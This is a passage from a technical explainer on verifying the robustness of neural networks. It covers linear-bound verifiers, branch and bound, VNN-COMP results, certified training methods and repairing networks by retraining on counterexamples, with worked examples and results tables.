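2. It replaces each of these outputs with one of its two lines. If the weight is positive, it uses the lower line, and if the weight is negative, the upper one. Either choice can only lower the result.
3. The result is now a sum over the inputs of those ReLUs, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The verifier substitutes these sums and collects the terms.
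4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer until only the network's own inputs remain.

This gives m(x) ≥ w·x + c for every x in the perturbation set, with fixed numbers w and c. The smallest value of the right-hand side has a simple formula. For an ℓ∞ set around x₀ it is

w·x₀ + c − ε·(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

If this number is positive, the label holds on the whole set. For an ℓ2 set, the length of w replaces the sum in brackets. The bounds l and u for each hidden unit come from applying the same procedure to that unit instead of the margin, starting with the first layer.

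The two-input classifier from the first section shows the gain over intervals. Around (1, 1), its margin is m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5. For ε below 1 the first ReLU is always on. The input of the second ranges from −2ε to 2ε, so its upper line is y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε. Its weight is negative, so the upper line is the one to use:

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 2·[(x₁ − x₂)/2 + ε] − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 2ε − 0.5.

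The two x₁ terms cancel. The smallest possible x₂ is 1 − ε, so m ≥ 1.5 − 4ε, which is the exact minimum. Interval arithmetic gave only 1.5 − 6ε.

On deep networks, each undecided ReLU adds some error, so the bound is rarely exact. Any slope λ from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, but some values give better bounds. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, had to give both lines the same slope. Because CROWN chooses the slopes separately, it certified distances up to 26% larger. It took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 units. It also handles smooth units such as the sigmoid, because it works with any curve that fits between two lines.

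Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact distance to the nearest counterexample for small digit classifiers and compared it with the best distance that Fast-Lin and similar fast methods could certify. In ℓ∞, the certified distance was less than half the true one. These networks had not been trained for verification, and training a network so that the verifier's bounds are tight can shrink the gap considerably.

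### Splitting until the answer is clear

To see how a split settles an "unknown" verdict, take the same classifier around (0.9, 1.1) with ε = 0.45. The second ReLU's input now ranges from −1.1 to 0.7, and the linear bound on the margin comes out at −0.1. The verifier splits on this ReLU:

- If it is off, m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.6.
- If it is on, m = −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1.

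Both bounds are positive, so the label holds on the whole square. With ε = 0.5, the first bound is still positive, but the second falls to −0.1. The input (1.4, 0.6) attains that bound and is a real counterexample, because it scores 2 for A and 2.1 for B. A single split therefore settles both cases, which were "unknown" without it.

Researchers call this procedure branch and bound. In a larger network, the verifier repeats it on every unresolved case. Once it has settled whether each ReLU in a case is active or inactive, the network is linear there and a linear program gives the exact answer, so the process must end.

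α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier of recent years, combines this search with CROWN's bounds. Its developers describe it in the report on the field's annual competition by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the program adjusts by gradient ascent to raise the bound. The β brings in the information from the splits. In a case where a ReLU is on, its input z cannot be negative, so the verifier may subtract β·z from the margin for any β ≥ 0 and still have a valid lower bound. A good choice of β penalises inputs outside the case and so tightens the bound inside it.

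All of these steps are matrix operations that graphics processors carry out quickly. The program can split the range of an input instead of a ReLU. For smaller networks, it uses the mixed-integer constraints of Tjeng and colleagues, with CROWN's bounds as l and u. In 2025 the developers added a step that discards parts of a case already known to be safe, which cut the running time by more than half in checks of neural controllers.

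### From single verdicts to certified accuracy

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine exactly how many test images a digit classifier gets right under every permitted change. They gave the verifier up to 1,200 seconds for each of the 10,000 MNIST test images, with ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network misclassified 189 unchanged images, and the verifier found counterexamples for another 249. It proved local robustness for the remaining 9,562, so the certified accuracy was 95.62%. The run took about ten hours on eight processors.

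For several other networks, the time limit left a gap:

| Classifier | ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided images | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4,804 ReLUs, trained for verification | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.62% | none | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, same design, trained on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 99.04% | 92.79% | 3.00% | 136 s |
| MNIST, 500 ReLUs, trained with a different bound | 0.1 | 95.82% | 69.19% | 16.45% | 312 s |
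| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 2/255 | 60.86% | 49.80% | 0.36% | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual network with 107,496 units | 8/255 | 27.07% | 22.40% | 0.31% | 15 s |

The smallest network in the table was the hardest to verify, with about 300 of its 500 ReLUs undecided on a typical image. The largest had more than 100,000 units and was among the easiest for a complete verifier to handle, but it classified barely a quarter of the unchanged colour photographs correctly.

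For one small MNIST network, the mixed-integer program certified 90.26% of the test images, up from 84.59% with the best earlier method. For another network, with ε = 0.4, projected gradient descent found no adversarial example for 60.78% of the images, but only 51.02% were robust.

Recent verifiers work on harder images. In the 2025 competition, one set of problems used CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, and two residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. With a limit of 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN proved 100 of the 200 problems, found counterexamples for 29 and did not resolve the other 71. The organisers had removed the images that plain CROWN could already prove and kept only a few with known adversarial examples, so α,β-CROWN's 50% is a success rate on problems chosen to be difficult. It is not a certified accuracy and is not comparable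 with the figures in the table.

### The verification competition

The competition, VNN-COMP, grew out of a 2019 workshop and has taken place every year since 2020. The seventh was in Lisbon in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it aims to compare objectively how fast the methods are and how well they scale, and that the organisers run every tool on standard hardware. The detailed results here are from the sixth, held in Zagreb in July 2025.

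Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. The main track had 16 benchmarks, each a set of related networks and specifications, with at most six hours of computing time per benchmark. A tool earned 10 points for a correct "proved" or "violated" and none for "unknown", and it received a heavy penalty for a wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark scored 100 and the others received a proportional share, so the maximum total was 1,600.

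| Tool | Main method | Score | Proved | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | bounds combined with learning from failed cases | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | zonotopes with splitting | 987.2 | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | star sets | 796.4 | 747 | 354 |
| nnenum | star sets | 740.3 | 810 | 786 |
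| SobolBox | sampling and local search | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 |

Zonotopes and star sets are geometric shapes that enclose all the values a layer can produce. SobolBox only samples inputs, and its developer says its "proved" verdicts are unsound.

Progress is clearest on the aircraft networks. Reluplex had needed days for some of the requirements and had failed on others. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each settled all 186 combinations of network and requirement, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement. On a benchmark of 100 logic puzzles, encoded much as in the NP-completeness proof, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved every puzzle, but nnenum solved 44.

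On 13 of the 16 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN solved 2,318 of 2,417 problems, or 96%. It solved every problem on ten of these benchmarks, 99% on an indoor object recognition set, 85% on a set of plain image classifiers with short time limits, and 64.5% on CIFAR-100. The overall share makes the field look somewhat better than it is, because 1,080 of the problems came from a single benchmark with very small sentence classifiers.

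α,β-CROWN missed a perfect score only on CIFAR-100 and on the indoor set, and both results are open to doubt. NNV topped the CIFAR-100 ranking with 190 "proved" verdicts, although α,β-CROWN had found 29 counterexamples among the same 200 problems, so at least 19 verdicts conflict. When Kaulen and colleagues rescored the competition with a small allowance for rounding errors in counterexamples, α,β-CROWN received the full 1,600 points.

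A ranking can also hide the value of lower-placed tools. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, where NNV means neural network verification in general, found that the best verifiers complement one another. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other could not. Someone who needs a particular certificate therefore has good reason to try more than one verifier.

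### Which networks remain out of reach

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle it. In 2025, three tools solved all 21 problems on a benchmark with image generators of up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs could vary in those problems, so a verifier can make progress by dividing the input ranges. In the CIFAR-100 problems, all 3,072 inputs could vary, and the best tool failed on more than a third of the selected images even though the networks had fewer than 4 million parameters.

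The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, a photograph classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. It was in the secondary track, and its specifications covered changes to anywhere from one pixel value to all 150,528. The competition also included transformers, the design behind most current language models, but they were far smaller. The α,β-CROWN team contributed two image transformers and kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. These two had at most 76,000 parameters and classified only about 60% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly.

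The text benchmark avoided the problem differently. A language model first converted each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifiers then analysed a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that took 30 such numbers as input. A proof covers a box of these numbers, drawn around reworded versions of a sentence generated for the benchmark. It does not cover a rewording that the language model places outside the box.

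Complete verifiers can settle most questions about networks with few varying inputs, and many about image classifiers with a few million parameters, especially if training kept most ReLUs stable. Full-size image transformers and language models with billions of parameters are much larger than any network in the 2025 verification competition.

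## Training with the verifier's bounds, from 2018

From 2018, researchers tried to turn "unknown" results into proofs by changing the network rather than improving the verifier. They put the verifier's lower bound on the margin into the training loss, so that each training step adjusted the weights to raise that bound. The digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues could verify in 3.5 seconds per image was trained this way.

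### Two losses around the worst case

Training minimises a loss, a number that is small when the correct class scores well above the others. Write d_j(x) = f_y(x) − f_j(x) for the lead of the correct class y over class j. The margin is the smallest of these leads. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is

L(x, y) = log(1 + Σ exp(−d_j(x))), with the sum over all classes j other than y.

In *Towards deep learning models resistant to adversarial attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) set the goal of minimising the loss at the worst point of the perturbation set:

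L_worst(x, y) = max L(x′, y), with the maximum over all x′ in the perturbation set of x.

Computing this maximum is as hard as complete verification, so training needs a substitute. Adversarial training runs an attack, usually some steps of projected gradient descent, and takes the loss at the worst point x_adv that the attack finds:

L_adv(x, y) = L(x_adv, y).

The attack runs afresh on every batch of training images, whereas the loops of the next section add single failures to the data. Certified training replaces each lead with a number b_j that a verifier has proved to be no greater than d_j(x′) anywhere in the perturbation set:

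L_cert(x, y) = log(1 + Σ exp(−b_j)).

Smaller leads mean a larger loss, so L_adv ≤ L_worst ≤ L_cert. If L_cert falls below log 2, about 0.69, every b_j must be positive, which proves that the label holds on the whole set.

The two-input classifier from the first section shows the difference. With A as the correct class at (1, 1) and ε = 0.3, the losses are:

| Where the margin comes from | Margin | Loss |
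|---|---|---|
| Unchanged input | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Attack that stops at (0.7, 0.7) | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| True worst point, (1.3, 0.7) | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Interval bound | −0.3 | 0.85 |

Suppose training can change only w, the factor of 2 in front of the second ReLU in B's score. The interval bound on the margin is then 0.9 − 0.6w, so certified training lowers w, and the bound becomes positive once w is below 1.5. Adversarial training with the attack that stops at (0.7, 0.7) does not change w, because the second ReLU is zero there.

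Lowering w can make the network less accurate. The network classifies (1.5, 0.5) as B only while w is above 1.5. If B is the right answer, the network starts to get that input wrong just when intervals can certify (1, 1). The split into cases proved that the original network was already robust at ε = 0.3, so the new error comes from the looseness of the bound, and a tighter bound would have avoided it.

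### Linear bounds, intervals and a mixture

Wong and Kolter (2018) trained with a fairly tight bound in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. They replaced each undecided ReLU with the triangle that encloses its graph, which turns the search for the smallest lead into a linear program. Any permitted solution of a companion problem, called the dual, gives a valid lower bound on that lead. They computed such a solution in one backward pass through the network, much as CROWN does. But the triangles depend on the range of every hidden unit, and bounding those ranges takes many more passes.

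Gowal and colleagues used intervals instead, which are much faster to compute. Their difficulty was that intervals widen from layer to layer, and in an untrained network they are soon too wide to guide training. They therefore raised ε slowly from zero over hundreds of epochs, or passes through the training data. During this ramp-up they also shifted the weight from the ordinary loss to the certified one:

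κ·L(x, y) + (1 − κ)·L_cert(x, y), with κ falling from 1 to 0.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) shortened the training schedule in *Fast certified robust training with short warmup*. They chose initial weights that keep the intervals from growing too large early in training, and they added a penalty that controls how many units are on or off. Later interval methods use both techniques.

*Towards stable and efficient training of verifiably robust neural networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced CROWN-IBP, which computes intervals for the hidden units and runs CROWN's backward pass only for the final scores. During the ramp-up, training moves gradually from this mixed bound to pure intervals.

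### Why looser bounds can train better

Researchers have had more success training networks with intervals, the loosest of the common bounds, than with tighter bounds. De Palma (2026) calls this counter-intuitive in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. A tighter bound is closer to the true worst case, so one would expect it to train better networks.

One explanation is that linear bounds can jump when the weights change slightly, and training by small steps works poorly with such jumps. A common rule in CROWN, for example, gives the lower line slope 1 if a unit's upper limit u exceeds −l, where l is its lower limit, and slope 0 otherwise. A tiny change in a weight can therefore switch the slope and shift the bound abruptly. Interval bounds change continuously because they consist of sums, absolute values and ReLUs. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022)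 blamed discontinuity and sensitivity of this kind in *On the paradox of certified training*.

The other explanation is that a network trained with intervals adapts to them. Intervals are loose on an ordinary network, but training can push the weights towards values for which the intervals are nearly exact. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Understanding certified training with interval bound propagation*. They divided the width of the best possible box around a network's outputs by the width of the interval box, so a value of 1 means that the intervals are exact. Training with intervals raised this ratio by severely constraining the weights, while other methods did not raise it.

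The advantage of loose interval bounds, however, depends on the size of the perturbation set. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, compared the main methods on a common benchmark. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP had a certified accuracy of 57.11%, compared with 55.99% for plain intervals. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP had 32.59% and plain intervals had 35.28%. Kaulen and colleagues found a matching pattern when they tuned CROWN-IBP in their 2026 study of certified training. The best networks at 2/255 kept some weight on the linear bounds until the end of training, while those at 8/255 needed almost pure intervals.

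### Bounding less than the whole set

More recent methods constrain the weights less because they train without a proved upper bound. They rely on a complete verifier to supply the proofs after training.

SABR, from *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2023), computes interval bounds over a small box inside the perturbation set. An attack first searches the set for a point with high loss. SABR then centers a box of radius τ·ε, with τ between 0 and 1, as close to that point as it can while keeping the whole box inside the set. It uses the interval bound on the loss over this box as the training loss.

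In the earlier two-input classifier, with ε = 0.3 and τ = 1/3, an attack that finds (1.3, 0.7) gives a small box centred on (1.2, 0.8) with radius 0.1. Interval analysis over this box gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the margin, which is much closer to the true minimum of 0.3 than the full square's bound of −0.3. But if the attack stops at (0.7, 0.7), the box is centred on (0.8, 0.8) and the bound is 0.5, which is above the true minimum. The loss is then no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

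MTL-IBP keeps the full set and mixes the two losses:

α·L_cert(x, y) + (1 − α)·L_adv(x, y).

At α = 0 this is adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is interval training. In *Expressive losses for verified robustness via convex combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024) argued that such a continuous range of trade-offs makes a training loss effective. SABR has the same property, because its box can grow from a single point to the full set.

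The best mixtures can give the certified loss very little weight. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma used α = 0.004 at ε = 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. The small weight matters because L_cert can be far larger than L_adv. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) varied the weight of the interval loss in a similar method on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As they lowered it from 0.05 to 0.0005, clean accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

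These results limit the second explanation for the success of intervals. Mao and colleagues found that at small ε the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the least exact intervals, but at larger ε the relationship was unclear. Constraining the weights until the intervals are nearly exact helps a fast verifier, but it can lose accuracy that a complete verifier could certify.

### Results on a common benchmark

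Before CTBench, most papers copied the results of competing methods from earlier publications, even though the verifiers, time limits and training schedules differed. Mao and colleagues put the methods into one library, tuned each of them and used the same seven-layer convolutional network throughout. They also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer using averages over the current batch. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

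| Training | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27% / – | 91.27% / – | 47.96% / – |
| Adversarial | 88.67% / about 0% | 78.71% / about 0% | 46.78% / about 0% |
| Intervals (IBP) | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 28.44% / 22.14% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
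| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

The zeros for adversarial training come from tests of only ten images per network, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. De Palma tested 500 images per adversarially trained network, and the verifier certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, none on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 17.4% on TinyImageNet. Adversarial training can therefore make a network certifiable on some images, though on far fewer than certified training does.

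Fair tuning also reduced the lead of the best recent methods over intervals. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, their published certified accuracy was 0.52 percentage points higher, but in CTBench the lead was 0.15 points. The methods largely fail on the same images. Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, 452 had no certificate from any of the six certified training methods. If the methods failed independently, there would be almost no such images, so some images seem to be hard for certified training in general.

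Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network whose behaviour the new network learns to imitate. De Palma's CC-Dist makes the values in the last hidden layer resemble the teacher's. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, makes the new network's class probabilities on an attacked image match the teacher's probabilities on the clean one. Meanwhile, Kaulen and colleagues kept the existing methods and ran an automated search over their settings. The best results include:

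| Data and ε | Training | Reported by | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | De Palma | 55.13% | 35.52% |
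| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | De Palma | 43.78% | 27.88% |

Kaulen and colleagues disregard gaps of up to half a percentage point, because retraining with another random seed can produce them. By that standard, AD-CERT and CC-Dist tie in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in this table, and CC-Dist has better clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP leads by about 2.5 points, so retuning an existing method helped more than introducing a new one.

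A teacher improves certified accuracy at small ε. Over six repetitions on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, De Palma measured an average certified accuracy of 64.43% with a teacher and 63.51% without one, and clean accuracy also rose. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about one percentage point, but the difference in certified accuracy was within experimental error.

Certified accuracy at 8/255 has almost stopped improving. The interval training of Shi and colleagues had reached 34.97% in 2021, less than one point below AD-CERT. SortNet, a different kind of network, does better, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean accuracy. It limits every layer so that changing the input by at most ε changes no score by more than ε. A margin above 2ε therefore proves that the prediction cannot change. At 2/255, however, SortNet's certified accuracy is only 56.94%, well below that of the methods in the table.

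All of these figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose their training settings using results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues and De Palma both did this to keep their figures comparable. When Kaulen's group instead chose settings using images held back from the training data, the trade-offs on CIFAR-10 were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255.

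### What the certificates cost

The main drawback is lower accuracy on unmodified images. The seven-layer network classifies 91.27% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after ordinary training. The AD-CERT versions classify 79.21% correctly at ε = 2/255 and 53.69% at 8/255, a loss of 12 and 38 percentage points. But the verifier can certify about two thirds of the test images against changes of up to two brightness levels per pixel, or just over a third against changes of up to eight.

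Certified training can also reduce measured robustness. At 8/255 in CTBench, a strong form of adversarial training gave 78.95% clean accuracy, and 42.48% of the test images withstood a demanding set of attacks. With AD-CERT, clean accuracy was 25 points lower and 36.69% of the test images withstood the attacks, but robustness was proved for 35.84% of the test images. The losses are much smaller on MNIST, where Melis and colleagues report 99.25% clean and 98.53% certified accuracy at ε = 0.1.

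Part of the loss seems to come from units that training switches off. A ReLU that is off throughout the perturbation set outputs zero and adds nothing to the width of later intervals. Switching it off therefore tightens the bound but leaves the network with fewer active units. Mao and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 none of the certified training methods activated more units when ε was large.

Training and verification also take considerable computation. De Palma needed about five hours on one graphics processor to train a CIFAR-10 network. For a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, training took about four days and verification about twelve. The resulting network classified 28.17% of the images correctly, and the verifier certified 13.96%. Shorter time limits can greatly reduce verification time. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit per image on CIFAR-10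 from 1,000 to 100 seconds, the time for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and the same settings still came out best.

### Why the finished network still needs a verifier

Certifying a new input requires running a sound verifier on it with the final weights, even if the training loss was low. L_cert is a proved bound for one training image, its perturbation set and the weights at that step. A new image has a different perturbation set, which the training bounds don't cover. With SABR and MTL-IBP, a low loss doesn't prove robustness even around the training images, because part of the loss comes from an attack that may have missed the worst point.

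The share of images certified depends heavily on the verifier. For the original MTL-IBP network, CROWN alone certifies 51.35% of the CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, while branch and bound certifies 63.24%. Kaulen and colleagues retrained several networks with their published settings and checked them only with CROWN. The two older methods, CROWN-IBP (53.97%) and plain intervals (53.21%), scored higher than MTL-IBP (50.09%) and SABR (46.29%). The newer methods' lead at this ε therefore depends on having time to run a complete verifier such as branch and bound.

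The certificates also do not cover other kinds of change. Mao and colleagues tested MNIST networks on digits with 15 types of corruption that were absent from the training data. Compared with ordinary training, certified training helped with some types and hurt with others, including changes in brightness.

Branch and bound is also too slow to check each input as it reaches a deployed system, as De Palma acknowledges. Intervals are fast enough for that, and Kaulen and colleagues want the field to aim for networks that take little computation to verify. Such a check would show only whether the network's answer is stable, because nobody has yet labeled the new input.

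## Retraining on counterexamples until none is left, from 2018

Certified training uses a verifier's bound in every training step. A developer who already has a trained network can use the verifier less often by finding inputs where the network fails, retraining it on them, and repeating until the verifier returns "proved". Pulina and Tacchella did this in 2010 on a network with three hidden units. From 2018, researchers applied the loop to object detectors, aircraft networks and image classifiers, and later studied whether it always ends.

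### The loop

A typical version has five steps:

1. Search for counterexamples with a fast attack.
2. If the attack finds none, run a sound verifier. If the verifier returns "proved", stop and keep the network.
3. Add any counterexamples from the attack or the verifier to a list.
4. Retrain the network on its original data, with a penalty for each listed counterexample that it still gets wrong.
5. Go back to step 1.

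Only "proved" ends the loop with a guarantee. If the verifier returns "unknown", the developer has to allow more time or give up.

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, define the penalty precisely. They convert the specification into a satisfaction function s(x), which is negative exactly when the network violates the specification at x. For local robustness, s is the margin. If several conditions must all hold, s is the smallest of their values, and if one of several is enough, s is the largest. Retraining then minimises

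L(θ) + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −s(xᵢ)), with the sum over the listed counterexamples.

Here θ denotes the network's weights and L the original training loss. A counterexample adds nothing to the sum once the network handles it correctly. Each μᵢ starts at 1, and the program doubles it whenever retraining fails to fix that counterexample. Training therefore starts with a mild correction and lets the original loss rise further only if milder corrections fail.

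### Where the correct answers come from

For local robustness, a counterexample gets the same label as the input at the centre of the perturbation set. This label is correct only if the analyst chose a set in which the true class never changes.

Other specifications only exclude some answers. For example, a rule that an aircraft network must never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option doesn't determine which option should be worst. In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) count the need for labels as a weakness of retraining, since someone may have to collect more data to get them. They add that training by gradient descent does not guarantee correct outputs even on the counterexamples already found. The penalty above needs no labels, because s needs only the specification, but it doesn't provide that guarantee,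 so the program has to check every listed counterexample after each retraining.

### Two rounds on the two-input classifier

The two-input classifier from the first section shows why one repair may not be enough. Its margin for class A is

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − w·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5, with w = 2.

At ε = 0.5 around (1, 1), some points in the square are not labeled A. Suppose the search returns the counterexample (1.4, 0.5), where the margin is −0.4, and retraining may change only w. The margin at that point is 1.4 − 0.9w, so lowering w to 1.55 raises it to 0.005. But the margin at the corner (1.5, 0.5) is 1.5 − w, which is still negative, at −0.05.

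| w | Smallest margin on the square | Counterexample returned | Margin there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | (1.4, 0.5) | −0.4 |
| 1.55 | −0.05 | (1.5, 0.5) | −0.05 |
| 1.4 | 0.1 | none | – |

The second round lowers w to 1.4. The verifier then proves that the margin is positive by splitting on the second ReLU. When that ReLU is off, the margin is at least 0.5. When it is on, the margin is −0.4x₁ + 2.4x₂ − 0.5, whose minimum is 0.1, at (1.5, 0.5). Interval arithmetic alone gives a lower bound of −0.9, so it would have returned "unknown" for the repaired network.

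If the search had returned the worst point, (1.5, 0.5), in the first round, the developer would have seen that w had to fall below 1.5, and one repair would have been enough.

### Adding counterexamples to the training data

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) ran the retraining loop without a verifier. They retrained squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars in road scenes. Their image generator placed one to three cars on a road background and varied the cars' positions and the image's brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour. Because the generator placed the cars, it could supply the correct boxes automatically.

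They measured precision, the share of predicted boxes that match a car, and recall, the share of cars that the network finds. An image counted as a counterexample if either figure was below 75%. The original network, trained on 1,500 generated images, averaged about 98% on both measures in an ordinary test. Random sampling of the generator's settings still turned up 1,500 counterexamples. Dreossi and colleagues added half of them to the training data and tested on the other half:

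| Training data | Precision on unseen counterexamples | Recall on unseen counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 61.7% | 74.3% |
| Plus cropped, flipped and blurred copies | 69.1% | 80.8% |
| Plus 750 counterexamples | 76.3% | 86.7% |

The network therefore improved on failures it had not seen in training, and counterexamples helped more than ordinary altered copies. But both halves came from the same generator, so the test doesn't show how well the network would do on real photographs.

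In a separate experiment, Dreossi and colleagues repeated the search and retraining three times. Finding the counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped a fourth search after more than 50 hours. Precision and recall on ordinary test images stayed above 98%. They treat the growing search time as informal evidence of increasing assurance. The longer searches do suggest that failures were becoming rarer, but the remaining ones were still serious. The network tested in the third search had a precision of only 53% on the counterexamples found there.

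They also recorded the features of each failure in an "error table". One pattern was that the network missed white cars driving away from the camera on forest roads. Sampling guided by the table found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for purely random sampling. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, includes the augmentation method and the error table.

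### Repairs that end with a proof

SpecRepair adds a verifier to the end of such a loop. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues search for counterexamples with a general-purpose optimiser that tries to minimise s. When it finds none, they call the verifier ERAN, usually only once. If ERAN finds a counterexample, the loop continues.

The experiments compared SpecRepair with two other programs, DL2 and nRepair, and checked every result with the verifier ERAN. DL2 adds logical constraints to the training loss but doesn't prove that the trained network satisfies them. nRepair sends inputs that violate the specification to a modified copy of the network and all other inputs to the original. The tests used the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, an MNIST digit classifier and a CIFAR-10 photograph classifier. Each image task required local robustness around one image at ε = 0.03.

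| Tasks | Program | Proved repairs | Median accuracy afterwards | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 aircraft | SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| 36 aircraft | nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| 36 aircraft | DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |
| 100 MNIST | SpecRepair | 100 | 96.0% | 164 s |
| 100 MNIST | nRepair | 84 | 97.3% | 36 s |
| 100 MNIST | DL2 | 10 | 91.9% | 18,839 s |
| 100 CIFAR-10 | SpecRepair | 88 | 69.6% | 4,270 s |
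| 100 CIFAR-10 | DL2 | 100 | 61.8% | 26,724 s |

The training data for the aircraft networks is not public, so accuracy for them means agreement with the original network on randomly sampled inputs. nRepair was much faster and repaired one more network, but its repaired networks typically disagreed with the originals on about one input in eight. A fourth program, which uses a verifier to change the weights directly, ran out of time on every aircraft task.

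The success rate on the aircraft tasks depends heavily on one requirement. In 33 of the 36 tasks, the network had to stop rating "clear of conflict" as the worst option when the other aircraft was distant and slow. All 28 of SpecRepair's successes came from these 33 tasks. No program produced a proved repair for any of the other three, one of which combined five requirements.

On MNIST, accuracy fell from 97.8% to a median of 96.0% after SpecRepair made the network robust around a single image, or about 180 fewer correct answers on 10,000 test images. Repairing the network around ten images at once succeeded in all ten attempts, with a median accuracy of 93.1%. With 25 images, three of four attempts succeeded.

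On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 69.6%. The original network had probably not been fully trained, and SpecRepair continued training it on the original data, so these figures do not isolate the repair's effect on accuracy.

### Starting from fresh weights in every round

In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024) train a new network from random weights in each round, using the original data plus all the counterexamples added so far.

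They label each counterexample with the closest output that the specification allows. If a network outputs 10 where the specification permits at most 0, the new label is 0. With several outputs, they minimise the sum of the squared changes, a quadratic program that standard software can solve. They then generate 20 noisy copies of each corrected example and keep those that obey the specification.

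The test networks take 28 facts about a room and score eight actions of a household robot. Under the first rule, mopping the floor must get the lowest score if a child is within 0.6 m. If a network gives mopping 0.6 and the lowest other action 0.4, the corrected label gives both 0.5, a tie that satisfies the rule. Under the second rule, mopping near a person must never score higher than mopping near an animal. Because this rule compares two situations, the verifier checks it by analysing two copies of the network together.

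Zavatteri and colleagues tried five network designs with three learning rates for each rule, and all 30 runs ended with a proof.

| Rule | Rounds | Total time | Test loss before | Test loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child nearby | 16 to 65 | 14 minutes to 2.5 hours | 0.059 to 0.066 | 0.061 to 0.067 |
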